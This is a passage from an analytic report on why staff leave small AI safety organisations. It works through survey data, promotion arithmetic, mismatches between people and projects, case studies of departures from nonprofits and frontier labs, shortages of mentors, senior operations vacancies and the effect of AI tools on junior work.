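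### What nonprofit staff give as reasons

In surveys of American nonprofit employees, limited growth opportunities rank near the top of the reasons for leaving. The Nonprofiteers' *Social Impact Staff Retention 2024* (2024) covers the first survey in a series, which had 260 respondents in autumn 2023. It reports that 74% were looking for a new job or expected to within the year. Their reasons included a lack of clear growth opportunities (58%), too much responsibility with too little support (58%), and pay and benefits (57%).

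The second survey gave similar results a year later. In *The people behind nonprofit impact*, Flores Vryn and Wildstein (2025) report that 67% were looking for a new job or soon would be. Limited growth was a reason for 54%, compared with 59% for workload and lack of support, 52% for unsupportive management and 50% for pay.

The ranking of these reasons means little. About 193 people in the first survey were looking for jobs, so even with a random sample each percentage could be off by about seven points. The sample wasn't random, although the organisers describe it that way. They recruited through social networks and by contacting nonprofits, and people who are unhappy at work have more reason to answer a survey about staff retention. Respondents could also give several reasons, so the surveys can't establish that more than half would have stayed if promoted.

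The surveys also didn't follow people to see who left. The first report compares its 74% with an average of 65% across all industries, so most people were apparently looking for a job, and they can't all have found one within the year.

Among staff with less than ten years' experience, 82% were looking for a new job or soon would be, compared with 69% of those with more experience. This fits a shortage of senior posts, since people early in their careers have the most to gain from promotion. But young people also change jobs more often for many other reasons, such as moving city or finding out what they like.

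The surveys are least useful on employer size, because neither report separates small employers from large ones. They don't show whether someone at a charity with eight staff is more likely to complain about growth than someone at a charity with 800. "Growth" is also ambiguous. Besides promotions, the Nonprofiteers recommend courses, committee work and the chance to run a new project, all of which a group of eight can offer.

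### Why generalists have a harder climb

An organisation can sometimes promote a researcher without waiting for a vacancy. If it lets her lead her own research agenda, and can pay for it, she moves up while the existing research lead keeps his post. But an organisation needs only one head of operations, so an operations associate at the evaluator can become head only if the present one leaves or the job grows large enough to split.

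Moving to another employer is also harder for generalists. A researcher can show a hiring manager her papers, but 80,000 Hours points out that managers and operators can't so easily point to work that demonstrates their judgement. A colleague who has watched someone rescue a badly planned conference knows how good she is, but another employer will struggle to see that from her CV.

Experience is another obstacle. 80,000 Hours describes a top candidate for a senior operations role as someone who might have run operations while an organisation grew from a handful of people to 30 or more, or from 30 to over 100. An operations associate can't get that experience at a nonprofit that has had eight staff for four years, however well she does her job. The lack of growth makes it harder for her to get promoted there and to get a senior job elsewhere.

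A small set of interviews in 2026 with senior staff, mostly at field-building and governance organisations, found no standard route for generalists. Researchers can at least see the next step, from a course to a fellowship to a job, even if it is hard to take. Generalists mostly came in through someone they knew, and the organisations disagreed about whether to look first for commitment to the mission or for professional skill. One small research organisation had recently filled its operations role through a referral and didn't see a problem. The interviewers were generalists trying to enter the field, which probably made them more likely to find a gap. Most of what they heard was about getting in, so it is less useful for judging what happens to people three years later.

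Some employers have a reason to limit promotion deliberately. A person who had run a small national AI safety group described a choice between a specialist whose prospects in the organisation would be severely limited and someone who shared its values and understood its strategy well enough to rise. An accountant might be happy to stay in the same role, but a capable programme manager who learns after a year that she will never have a say in strategy has a good reason to leave, even if a post above her becomes vacant.

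### Who wants to lead

The formula treats every junior as someone who wants promotion, but many researchers may not want it. In most organisations, leaders get more pay and status than the people doing the work, but AI safety doesn't reliably reward them this way. Running a nonprofit can bring much more risk and responsibility than being a respected technical researcher, with little extra pay or recognition. 80,000 Hours also notes that research often gets more acclaim than operations or strategy, especially outside the organisation, where a manager's contribution may be invisible.

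If only four of the evaluator's ten juniors want a senior post, each of those four has a 5% chance of promotion in a year with no growth, rather than the 2% average across all ten. The shortage of posts then matters less than it would if all ten wanted promotion.

Weak rewards may also lead to the wrong people being in charge. When a director leaves and the organisation can't find a replacement, a researcher may take over out of duty. This fills the vacancy, but it may turn a good researcher into a reluctant manager who is more likely to leave than before.

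For generalists, though, the alternative to leading is usually a less senior operations job that pays less. Promotion therefore rewards them roughly as it does people in other fields, so the people who most want senior posts may be those with the fewest routes to them. It is uncertain how common this is, because the argument about rewards is based on individual observations, not a comparison of salaries.

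### Senior jobs on the open market

Far more advertised jobs in AI safety are for senior people than for people early in their careers. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 vacancies at eight organisations on 17 June 2026, taken from the employers' hiring systems. Of these, 46% (about 32) had explicitly senior titles, such as director, principal or chief of staff. Only 6% (about four) were open to people early in their careers, meaning the title mentioned something like an internship or fellowship, or the description asked for no more than two years' experience.

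The count is small and relies mainly on job titles, about half of which didn't indicate a level. Some of the 32 may not be senior posts in the sense used here, since a chief of staff may not lead a team or function. Only 11 of the 69 advertisements gave a minimum number of years of experience. The median was four, which a junior who joined after a fellowship could reach fairly soon. The skew doesn't seem to come from the organisations' small size, since Anthropic's job board had a nearly identical share of early-career vacancies.

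These advertisements show juniors already in the field that senior jobs exist and that employers are trying to fill them. But employers often don't need to advertise a post when they promote someone internally, so a list of advertisements will contain few posts that went to insiders and many for which the employer had no suitable junior or preferred an outsider. The senior skew therefore can't show how often small organisations promote their own staff, which would require data on who got the jobs.

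80,000 Hours is more optimistic about how fast strong performers can advance, and the arithmetic supports this for organisations that are actually growing. At a nonprofit that doubles from 40 staff to 80 in a year, with one senior post for every five juniors at both sizes and a 10% vacancy rate, the average junior would have a 22% chance of promotion. If outsiders took half of the openings, the average junior's chance would still be 11%, and strong performers would have a better chance than that.

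80,000 Hours is advising experienced outsiders to apply for senior posts at small AI safety organisations, and each manager hired from a technology company takes a post that a junior employee might have had. The outsider may still be the better choice, and if she trains the juniors well, more of them will be ready for the next opening.

Growth is also uneven. The field is estimated to have grown from about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or roughly 40% a year. If the whole field were one organisation with the evaluator's ratios, each junior would have a 10% chance of promotion a year, or 5% if outsiders took half of the openings. A junior at a twelve-person evaluator that isn't growing has only a 2% chance of promotion there. If she is ready to lead, her best chance is probably at another organisation.

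A fast-growing field can therefore make it harder for employers that aren't growing to keep staff, while helping the field as a whole keep people. Those who leave for this reason would mostly be moving into bigger jobs. Employers could check this by recording the next job of everyone who resigns and whether the organisation had a comparable one to offer.

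## Projects that no longer fit the organisation

A senior post is of little use to someone who no longer wants to do the work it involves. The twelve-person evaluator has a grant to test models for dangerous abilities, and Hanna, the engineer who wrote its test software, joined to do that work. After three years she is a better engineer and knows where the tests fall short. She may also have changed her mind about which dangers matter most. But the evaluator is still testing models, as its director promised the funder, so Hanna would still be doing the same kind of work if she became head of testing.

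An employee may still want to work on a project after the organisation's priorities have changed. A new director or funder may have other priorities, and a project that was central can become hard to justify within a year.

### Means, willingness and belief

Hanna might want to follow models through tasks that last for weeks, but her employer can't afford the computing power. She might instead want to turn her results into proposals for regulators. That would cost little, but her employer doesn't want the project because the director thinks evaluators should stay out of politics. Or she might stop believing in the mission because she concludes that the tests mostly reassure people about models that companies would release anyway.

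One way to tell these situations apart is to imagine that a donor offers to pay for Hanna's whole project. If the director would accept and Hanna would stay, the obstacle was money. If the director would still refuse, they disagree about what the organisation is for. If Hanna would leave no matter what the donor paid for, she has lost faith in the organisation's work. Only the lack of money is clearly a problem of small organisations, though a reluctant director is also slightly less of an obstacle at a large one, which can more easily afford a side project.

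Larger organisations could more easily find suitable work for someone whose interests have shifted. As a rough illustration, if any one team's work had a 20% chance of suiting her, an employer with a single team could offer her something suitable 20% of the time. The chance would be 49% (1 − 0.8³) with three unrelated teams and 89% with ten. The real gain from size is smaller because teams in the same organisation tend to resemble each other. If half of the people whose interests shift have lost faith in the mission itself, no team will suit them, and the figures fall to 10%, 24% and 45%.

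A researcher who left METR for OpenAI after about 1.7 years seems to have done so almost entirely because METR lacked the means for their project. The researcher wanted to tell the world whether recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, is imminent, and thought OpenAI was a better place to model it. They felt very positive about METR and would have turned down many other roles at AI companies, so the project seems to have mattered more than any general dissatisfaction. A bigger grant might not have helped, because the attraction was probably OpenAI's internal data, which METR can't buy.

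Large, wealthy employers also run short of resources. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* relays a CNBC report that many researchers at Google DeepMind are frustrated because limited access to Google's own AI chips keeps them from running everything they want to, while Google sells access to the same chips to rivals such as Anthropic.

### The first employees of CFAR

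CFAR, the workshop nonprofit, lost many of its first staff. A colleague who had been there since 2012 thought they left partly because they grew excited about other ways of doing good, while CFAR wanted to keep to its workshops. It isn't obvious that more money would have made CFAR want these other projects.

The same colleague also mentioned personal reasons: burnout, a feeling of having learned most of what the job could teach, and a wish for experiences that were hard to combine with it. These probably overlapped. Someone who has run the same kind of workshop for three years may be tired, have stopped learning and want to do something else, and even she would find it hard to tell which of these made her leave.

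Around 2013, one of CFAR's founders guessed that many employees would become more capable at CFAR and then ask whether being one more staff member there was the best thing they could do. The founder also thought the chance to shape a new organisation attracts people who would be hard to recruit later. That appeal fades once the organisation has taken shape, even if nothing else about the job gets worse.

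Another employee denied that people had given up on the mission, and attributed most of the turnover to burnout and to people having strengths they could use better elsewhere. But all of these accounts come from people who had stayed, and the colleague from 2012 was reluctant to give details because that would have meant discussing individuals. The exchange is decent evidence that narrow scope was one cause of the departures, but it is a poor guide to how important that cause was. The founder also admitted to having been difficult to work with, which is unrelated to scope.

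### Epoch AI and Mechanize

In April 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, three researchers from Epoch AI, the nonprofit that tracks AI progress, launched a company called Mechanize. According to Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, Barnett had already left Epoch, while Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for about another month. Mechanize's stated aim was to fully automate the economy. AI models at the time were unreliable and couldn't carry out long plans, so the company would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data from which they could learn to do whole jobs.

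Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch in 2022, so a shortage of senior posts can't explain why he left. The founders' public case for the new company, Mechanize, was about the opportunity. Barnett wrote that the company was a bet that most of AI's value would come from automating work broadly, rather than from a small number of brilliant AI scientists. According to the company's website, workers earn about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. Dyos thought it unclear why Besiroglu was making the move. The announcement gave reasons for starting Mechanize but didn't mention whether the founders had asked to do anything similar at Epoch. It is hard to see how they could have done so there, since a nonprofit that publishes forecasts is an unlikely place for a business selling training environments.

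Critics saw the announcement as a betrayal. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt the development of powerful AI, called Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic took the announcement as near confirmation that Epoch's research had been contributing to work on more capable models. Others objected that money from safety donors had supported people who were now speeding up AI development. One of them noted that in early 2023 Epoch had been raising funds to cover its work until September 2025, and asked whether Epoch might owe some of the money back if its views had changed before it spent the grants.

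The founders' defenders replied that the founders' views had changed less than critics supposed. All three had expressed doubts about the standard arguments for AI risk for some time, including in long podcast interviews. If they believed that automation would make people much richer and that the danger was overrated, starting the company was consistent with their views. Some commenters also doubted that Epoch had ever been a safety organisation. Its forecasts and tests were useful to people whether they wanted to slow AI down or speed it up.

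Epoch did not immediately comment to the press, but it reposted the announcement and wished the founders well. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, then said publicly that he had helped to start Epoch to gather evidence on AI and its risks, and had grown more sceptical about the risks as he learned more. On balance he now favoured faster development. He worried less about a violent takeover by AI than about concentrated power and a gradual loss of human influence. He stressed that these were personal views and that Epoch's staff held a range of opinions, which he thought helped them work out what would happen.

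Whether the three had stopped believing in the mission therefore depends on what the mission was. If Epoch existed to describe AI progress accurately, they may have believed in it to the end and wanted to do something else. If it existed to reduce the risk of catastrophe, at least some of them had probably not believed in it for a while. Either way, Epoch's size doesn't seem to be why they left, because an Epoch with 500 staff would presumably not have set out to automate the economy either.

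CFAR also chose its early staff for their different outlooks, and its founder thought this made it both productive and an unusually difficult place to work. Employers that hire this way should expect some staff to eventually act on their disagreements, often by leaving. Hiring only people who agree with the mission might improve retention, but those people may change their minds within a few years. At an organisation that forecasts AI progress, such hiring could also make the forecasts worse.

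### From the EA Forum to Forethought

Lizka Vaintrob's job at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was in some ways too broad. *Announcing my departure from CEA (& sharing assorted notes)* covers her almost three years there, first on the events team and then, for about two years, on the team that runs the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. Vaintrob wrote a weekly digest and a monthly newsletter, led the moderators, ran a criticism contest and other events on the Forum, and helped with other CEA projects. Each seemed worth doing, but together they left little time for anything ambitious. For example, she had many ideas for improving the newsletter but never started a serious project to do it.

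Small teams often can't free someone to work on a larger project, even if the employer has no objection and could pay for it, because somebody still has to do routine work such as sending the newsletter. In a bigger team, one person could run the newsletter while another improved it. At Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society should prepare for very rapid change driven by AI, Vaintrob dealt with less than a tenth of the email and messages she had handled at CEA.

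CEA still had other work to offer Vaintrob. She spent some months mostly on projects unrelated to the Forum and narrowed her options to a new courses programme at CEA and research on how society can prepare for transformative AI. She seems to have decided based on which work she thought more valuable, and perhaps also on what she wanted to learn, since she described the research post as temporary by default and a chance to explore new areas.

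Bad supervision was not the reason either. Vaintrob credited her managers with helping her take on more ambitious work and worry less about small mistakes. When the Forum job came up, her manager on the events team told her she should absolutely apply. So CEA had already kept her once by letting her change teams. Other things did wear her down, including moderation, which took little time but was stressful, and the public scrutiny that came with the role.

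She still supported CEA after leaving, stayed on as an adviser to the moderators, and wouldn't have been very surprised to end up working there again. Some people do go back. One researcher left METR when it was still called ARC Evals, worked for a time on an ambitious attempt to understand how AI models work internally, and rejoined in August 2024. The researcher later considered leaving a mistake, though a reasonable one given what was known at the time. A retention rate would record a departure and then a new hire, but not that the organisation had a second chance because the two sides had parted on good terms.

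### Nine years of changing roles

Ajeya Cotra left the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, after more than nine years, even though her work there had been varied. She joined full-time in July 2016, when she was 21, and her roles included research, forecasting when powerful AI might arrive, running a hiring round, business operations, analysing how AI could cause a catastrophe, grantmaking and advising. The AI team grew to about 45 people while she was there. By the end she had considerable influence on how that team thought, and her manager expected her departure to worry many colleagues.

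Ajeya Cotra's *I'm never satisfied* (2026) frankly explains why she left. She would find a grand plan for having the most impact, throw herself into it, and realise after 6 to 18 months that she could achieve only a fraction of it and that other work was probably more important. She would then spend two to four months harshly criticising herself and searching until she found the next plan. She once took four months of leave to think it over, without success. When she tried to write her goodbye message, she first thought of saying that she had failed for years to add value despite having every opportunity, and might as well try somewhere else.

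Cotra kept losing confidence in her current project, although her employer had plenty of money and allowed her to try many things, and she still thought its work was extremely valuable. Her difficulty therefore doesn't fit neatly under means, willingness or belief. A wider choice of projects may have made it worse, because there was always another one that might matter more.

But the varied roles may also explain why she stayed for nine years. Each cycle of enthusiasm and doubt lasted between 8 and 22 months. At a nonprofit with a single project, her job would probably have ended with the first or second cycle. At Open Philanthropy, she could change roles instead. Her career there shows that the option to change roles is not always enough to keep someone indefinitely, but that option plausibly kept her much longer than she would otherwise have stayed.

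Cotra next went to METR to assess risks from AI, and for the first time she had a close team working on the same thing as her. In earlier writing projects she had faced weeks or months of doubt alone. At METR a co-author was available at any hour, and for long stretches they sat side by side and wrote every sentence together. When an argument seemed to be failing, they could usually fix it by talking. She wrote that she had never realised work could be so easy.

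But she discovered this after she arrived, and doesn't give the lack of such a team as her reason for leaving. It didn't end her doubts either, and six months later she was again asking who would read the report she had helped to write and whether she should be doing something else. She is one unusually self-critical person, and the job was still new. Still, her experience suggests that employers who worry about scope may be worrying about the wrong thing. An organisation of eight people can provide a shared project with one good collaborator, which a larger organisation can easily fail to do if it gives everybody their own agenda.

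### Leaving the frontier companies

Frontier AI companies can offer more money, more senior posts and a wider choice of projects than most small organisations can. Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and was head of safety systems three years later, a promotion that few nonprofits could match. He left in July 2026, during the merger of safety and research. Stan noted that the merger was the second time in less than two years that the company had made its safety organisation report to a research lead. The timing suggests that Heidecke's departure was connected to the merger, but doesn't prove it.

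Others said they left because of what their company was doing. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over its plans for advertising and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, resigned because the company sold AI to the military without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, which he regarded as breaking its founding promise. He recounts in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026) that he first spent months trying to change the policy from within. By August he was a visiting engineer at FAR.AI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026).

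As Turner saw it, his employer had taken a new direction that he disagreed with. That can happen at a small nonprofit too, but an employee there can raise objections directly with the director. At a company the size of Google, a research scientist may have far more resources for his own project but almost no influence over what the company sells.

The best-known resignation of the year was Jacob Coxon's, from Anthropic in September 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that he resigned because he feared AI that improves itself, and that he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He was not on a safety team. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he left two months before his shares would have vested. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and considered Anthropic by far the more responsible.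 According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he didn't accuse it of cutting corners on safety. He objected to the race between companies, which he thought could push even a careful one into taking greater risks, so no transfer within Anthropic could have met his objection.

Joe Benton led a safety research team at Anthropic and left shortly before Coxon did. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton argues that competition leads every frontier company to invest too little in safety, and that the public won't support restraint while it can't see what happens inside the companies. Benton therefore moved to METR to show that independent checks are possible. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for METR at about the same time (International Business Times, *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google*, 2026).

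Benton and the researcher who went from METR to OpenAI both wanted the outside world to know how close AI is to improving itself without much human help. The researcher thought the work required a place inside a frontier company, while Benton thought it required independence from all of them. An employee of Anthropic can't be an independent check on Anthropic, however large its safety team becomes, and an outside evaluator sees only what companies agree to share. Each kind of employer will therefore lose some people to the other, even if both treat their staff very well.

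Benton, Engels and Turner all left very large employers for much smaller ones, which counts against the claim that committed people leave small organisations for bigger jobs elsewhere. Their moves are weaker evidence about whether people will accept lower pay, because METR advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI companies. They also don't show how often people leave, since a few resignations from companies with several hundred safety staff between them are compatible with very good retention.

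Many people with the same fears stay. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that when Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger but kept his job. Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, describes safety researchers who feel trapped because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they may be contributing to enormous harm if they continue. Whether someone who shares that analysis stays or leaves can depend on how much good they think they can do from inside.

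In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, tried to influence that choice. He wrote *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) for researchers who had trained with him or on his work. He granted that they had real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argued that safety work at the companies wasn't slowing a dangerous race enough, and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to release. He also admitted that he had once believed what he needed to believe to continue research he loved.

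Bengio was trying to recruit his readers as well as persuade them. The year before, he had founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and the governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He told readers that LawZero and similar groups lacked time and people. His argument could still be right, but someone persuaded by it would need to compare what she could do at LawZero with what she could do in her current job. If many experienced people took his advice, small organisations would gain managers, but juniors hoping for promotion there would have fewer openings.

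### What people say when they leave

A public explanation for leaving may omit the reason. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, announced his departure in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". CNN (2026) reported that he didn't say why he was leaving, beyond feeling that it was time to move on and having seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. Readers could take the letter as a protest against the company or as a sign that he had simply had enough. Anthropic thanked him and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety.

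A departing employee's next job can be just as misleading about why they left. A research director at the UK's AI Security Institute left to start a nonprofit for alignment research, but *Reflections on AISI*, the director's own account, calls the institute "my favourite job to date" and gives family reasons for the move back to California. Sorting departures by destination alone would wrongly count this one as a case of someone outgrowing an employer.

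Public accounts of departures are also unrepresentative. Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views within two days, and *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) credits it with a surge of attention to AI risk. Someone who leaves a seven-person nonprofit because the director cancelled her project has no comparable audience, and she has good reason to keep quiet. Her next employer will probably ask the director for a reference, and may depend on the same funder. Public accounts therefore probably overstate how often people leave over principle, and understate how often they leave over a cancelled project or a colleague they couldn't work with.

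A farewell message can be sincere and still leave out most of what happened. Cotra's manager encouraged her to tell colleagues that she believed in their work, and she did so and meant it. She had spent more than an hour at her desk, holding back tears, trying to write something other than her first draft. Her colleagues learned from the message that she admired the team, and the rest appeared in an essay half a year later.

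## Too few managers and mentors

A junior researcher who likes her project can still make no progress if nobody has time to tell her that her experiment won't answer her question. That kind of supervision takes several hours of an experienced person's week, and a small organisation employs only a few experienced people.

In a research nonprofit with three senior researchers and twelve juniors, each senior might mentor four juniors for three hours a week each, or twelve hours in total. If one senior leaves, the other two could mentor six juniors each. Each would then have to cut every junior's time to two hours a week or spend six more hours a week on mentoring, which would probably come out of their own research time. If they won't take on more juniors, four juniors will have no mentor.

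The nonprofit has lost one of its fifteen staff but a third of its supervision. If a junior employee had left instead, the mentors would have had slightly more time for everyone else. An attrition rate would count both departures equally.

The loss is much easier to absorb if one of the juniors is ready to take over, because the nonprofit would then have three mentors for eleven juniors, or fewer than four juniors each. But someone has to have prepared her to mentor others. 80,000 Hours reports that many staff feel too pressed by urgent work to spend extra time on training, although some organisations now run discussion groups or pair new staff with internal mentors.

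The shortage can sustain itself. Because each senior researcher can guide only a few people well, a small organisation looks for recruits who need little guidance. Such recruits are hard to find, so the organisation grows slowly and its senior researchers keep doing much of the research themselves. Few junior researchers learn to run a project or supervise anyone. When the organisation next needs a senior researcher, it has to look outside, where it competes with other employers that have also trained few people.

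A simple formula shows how this could affect the whole field. Suppose each mentor has k juniors, a share r of juniors become mentors each year, and a share a of mentors leave the field. The number of mentors then grows each year by:

kr − a

If, for illustration, r is 5% and a is 15%, the number of mentors stays the same when each has three juniors. With four juniors each, it grows by 5% a year, so 100 mentors become about 163 after ten years. With two each, it shrinks by 5% a year, and 100 mentors become about 60 over the same period. An employer that lets its seniors mentor fewer people may get more research done this year, but if most employers do the same, the field runs short of seniors. Mentors can't solve this by taking on ten juniors each, because juniors who get little attention are less likely to become good mentors, so r would fall.

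Low staff retention also gives employers less reason to train people. Training takes senior staff's time, and if the trainee leaves after two years, her next employer gets most of the benefit. The field still gains a trained researcher, but that does little to help a director who needs results before the next grant application.

### What employers look for

For MATS Research, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 about the people they needed, and analysed the interviews. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and included nonprofits, companies, think tanks, funders and government bodies. The findings are a summary of impressions, without counts, and are weaker on governance because fewer of the interviews covered it.

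A shortage of senior people who could supervise others was a major obstacle to growth for technical organisations, even those with money to hire. They therefore wanted people who could set their own research agenda and contribute straight away, usually experienced researchers. Because a bad hire would take up supervision time they couldn't spare, they relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from someone they trusted. Even a three-month fellowship was often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision.

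Supervision wasn't the limit everywhere. Some larger organisations had the capacity to grow, but internal rules on headcount kept them from hiring.

BlueDot heard much the same from hiring managers at more than ten organisations in technical research, policy and communications. The managers wanted people who could take charge of work without much help. Even BlueDot's profile of an ideal engineer who leads no team includes knowing how to help a junior colleague who is stuck on a bug. The profiles are composites, and the article gives few details about the interviews and recommends BlueDot's own course.

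80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) is more encouraging for people with less experience. Several of the 38 leaders who responded thought that someone talented, or with one to three years of relevant experience, could learn enough about AI from a BlueDot course or a fellowship to get hired. They made an exception for technical research, which was the main subject of MATS's interviews, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. 80,000 Hours published the results in a newsletter for job hunters and didn't report how many leaders gave each answer.

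All three organisations train or advise applicants, so they have an interest in how people see the job market. This makes MATS's main finding somewhat more credible, since a programme that trains juniors has little to gain from announcing that employers can't absorb them. The three probably also spoke to some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their samples were separate.

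More money alone doesn't remove the limit. Coefficient Giving has hired several grantmakers straight from university or graduate school, and they soon handled large sums. But Luke Muehlhauser, who works there, wrote in the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that it could hire only so many early-career people before it needed more experienced managers.

### From hiring to retention

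None of these studies examined why people leave, so any conclusion about retention drawn from them is an inference. The safest inference is that losing a mentor does more damage than losing a junior employee, which follows almost directly from the shortage of supervisors.

It is less certain that many juniors are neglected. Employers hire selectively partly to avoid this, and an organisation that hires only people who can work alone may have few juniors who need more help than they get. It is also unclear how often neglected juniors resign. About half of the job seekers in the second survey of American nonprofit staff blamed unsupportive management, but there is no comparable figure for AI safety.

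Selective hiring could shorten people's stays. Someone who can run a research agenda with little help will have other offers, and may be able to get funding to start their own organisation. The employers MATS interviewed mostly wanted "Iterators", who run experiments quickly within an existing agenda, but most of the technical organisations expected "Connectors", who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years. In reply to a reader, MATS Research noted that most organisations are started by a single Connector and everyone else iterates. A ten-person nonprofit that hires a second Connector may not have the budget for a second agenda.

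Small organisations may also lose people who became managers reluctantly. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) argues that people who want to make a difference in AI safety generally want to do research rather than manage other people's research. A researcher who took over a team out of duty could perhaps hand it to a colleague later at a large employer, but a small one may have nobody else to run it, so she might have to resign to return to research.

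Employers could avoid some of this by hiring managers who aren't researchers. 80,000 Hours thinks project managers and executive coaches can manage research well without being great researchers. The people interviewed for *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* disagreed. One thought a strong project manager without a research background would struggle, while another thought they could learn the context in weeks.

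Advertisements for leadership jobs suggest that many employers already treat management and research as separate skills. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* identified 349 leadership posts advertised between March 2023 and March 2026, using title words such as "head" or "director". The job board had tagged 52% as needing management skills and only 8.6% as needing research skills. The tags cover only the most important skills for each job, so many of these leaders probably still need to understand research. The sample also includes heads of operations and policy, as well as people who supervise researchers.

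### Vacancies in senior operations

A nonprofit that can't find a head of operations usually still has to run payroll, sign contracts and recruit. If the research lead does this work, she has less time for junior staff. The vacancy also delays later hiring, because each new employee adds to the work that nobody is in charge of. The leaders in 80,000 Hours' survey named chiefs of staff among the hardest people to find.

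By a rough count, organisations filled only seven of the 27 senior operations roles they were recruiting for in the six months to mid-July 2026, though they filled some of the others the following month. Many of the searches had already lasted at least four months. In extreme cases, teams of fewer than ten people had devoted the equivalent of one full-time person to a search for several months.

These searches often attracted hundreds of applicants, so employers may be making the shortage worse. *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* draws on 25 further interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with people at organisations or in recruitment. One job had 670 applicants. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates who looked qualified to advance, yet some employers would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong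 person. An applicant for a job managing a small team went through eight hiring stages in eight months.

The sample leans towards applicants, who see the harm done by a slow search more clearly than that done by a bad hire. Employers have some reason to be careful, since one organisation found that candidates with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials. But a careful search also takes time from people who are already doing the vacant job on top of their own. Some founders may also be less ready for a senior colleague than they think, because a real head of operations has to be able to make decisions the founders would have made differently.

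Another option is to train someone who already works there. 80,000 Hours reports that many AI safety organisations have promoted early-career staff into senior operations posts because outsiders rarely understand their strategy well enough. One expert would accept a candidate with several fewer years of management experience if that person could stand in for the organisation's leaders on strategy. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety nonprofits, has said that great junior operations staff can often "eat their boss's job". The prospect of promotion gives some junior operations staff a reason to stay, but training them still takes time from a boss who knows how to do the job.

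### AI tools and junior work

The employers MATS interviewed expected to need fewer juniors within two to five years for technical execution, which means writing code and running experiments that someone else has designed. The employers found that experienced engineers got much more out of AI agents because these engineers noticed badly designed code and told the agent how to improve it. Juniors often accepted what the agent had written, and somebody later had to rewrite it.

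These were opinions from late 2025. When a reader asked how well MATS's similar 2024 report had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked but thought the broad direction had been right. AI agents have improved quickly since the interviews, so uncritical use of them may do less damage now, and the fall in demand for juniors could come towards the early end of the range.

AI agents could ease or worsen the shortage of mentors. An agent can answer many of the questions a junior would otherwise ask her mentor, which might allow each mentor to guide more people. But it can also do much of the work the mentor would have given the junior. Mentors then give up more when they train someone, because they could use the same hour to direct several agents. If employers respond by hiring fewer juniors, their senior staff will be less stretched for a while, but fewer people will be available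 to replace those who leave.

MATS's interviewees considered research taste, the ability to choose promising questions and plan a project of the right size, perhaps the hardest skill to develop. They expected it to become more important as AI takes over routine work. Juniors probably learn it best by working closely with someone who has it. If their employer has no time to supervise them, their old work may disappear before they are ready for anything else, and some of them will leave, voluntarily or not.

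### The Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) lost lead researchers and a promising cohort of juniors while it wasn't free to replace them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with three years of funding. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that in the early years it had only three salaried researchers besides the director. Just before the pandemic it had about 40 staff, too many to count as a small organisation by this report's definition.

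It also had plenty of money. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant came from what was then the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute. Much of it remained unspent because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and later stopped the institute from hiring at all.

In 2020 the faculty froze hiring and fundraising at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Every former staff member Ough interviewed for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* thought the faculty meant to hold back the institute's work. The faculty sometimes allowed exceptions after negotiation, but the freeze also applied to the Research Scholars Programme, which had given promising young researchers two years at the institute. As a result, FHI could not bring in junior researchers as it had before,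 and it could not easily replace the people who guided them.

The institute's contracts made a freeze especially damaging. Because the university made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, FHI hired people for two or three years at a time, and Sandberg estimates that it offered an extension to perhaps 30% of them. At that rate, it would need to replace at least seven of every ten hires within three years to stay the same size, so under a freeze it would shrink even if nobody resigned. Neither Sandberg nor Ough separates the people whose contracts ended from those who chose to leave.

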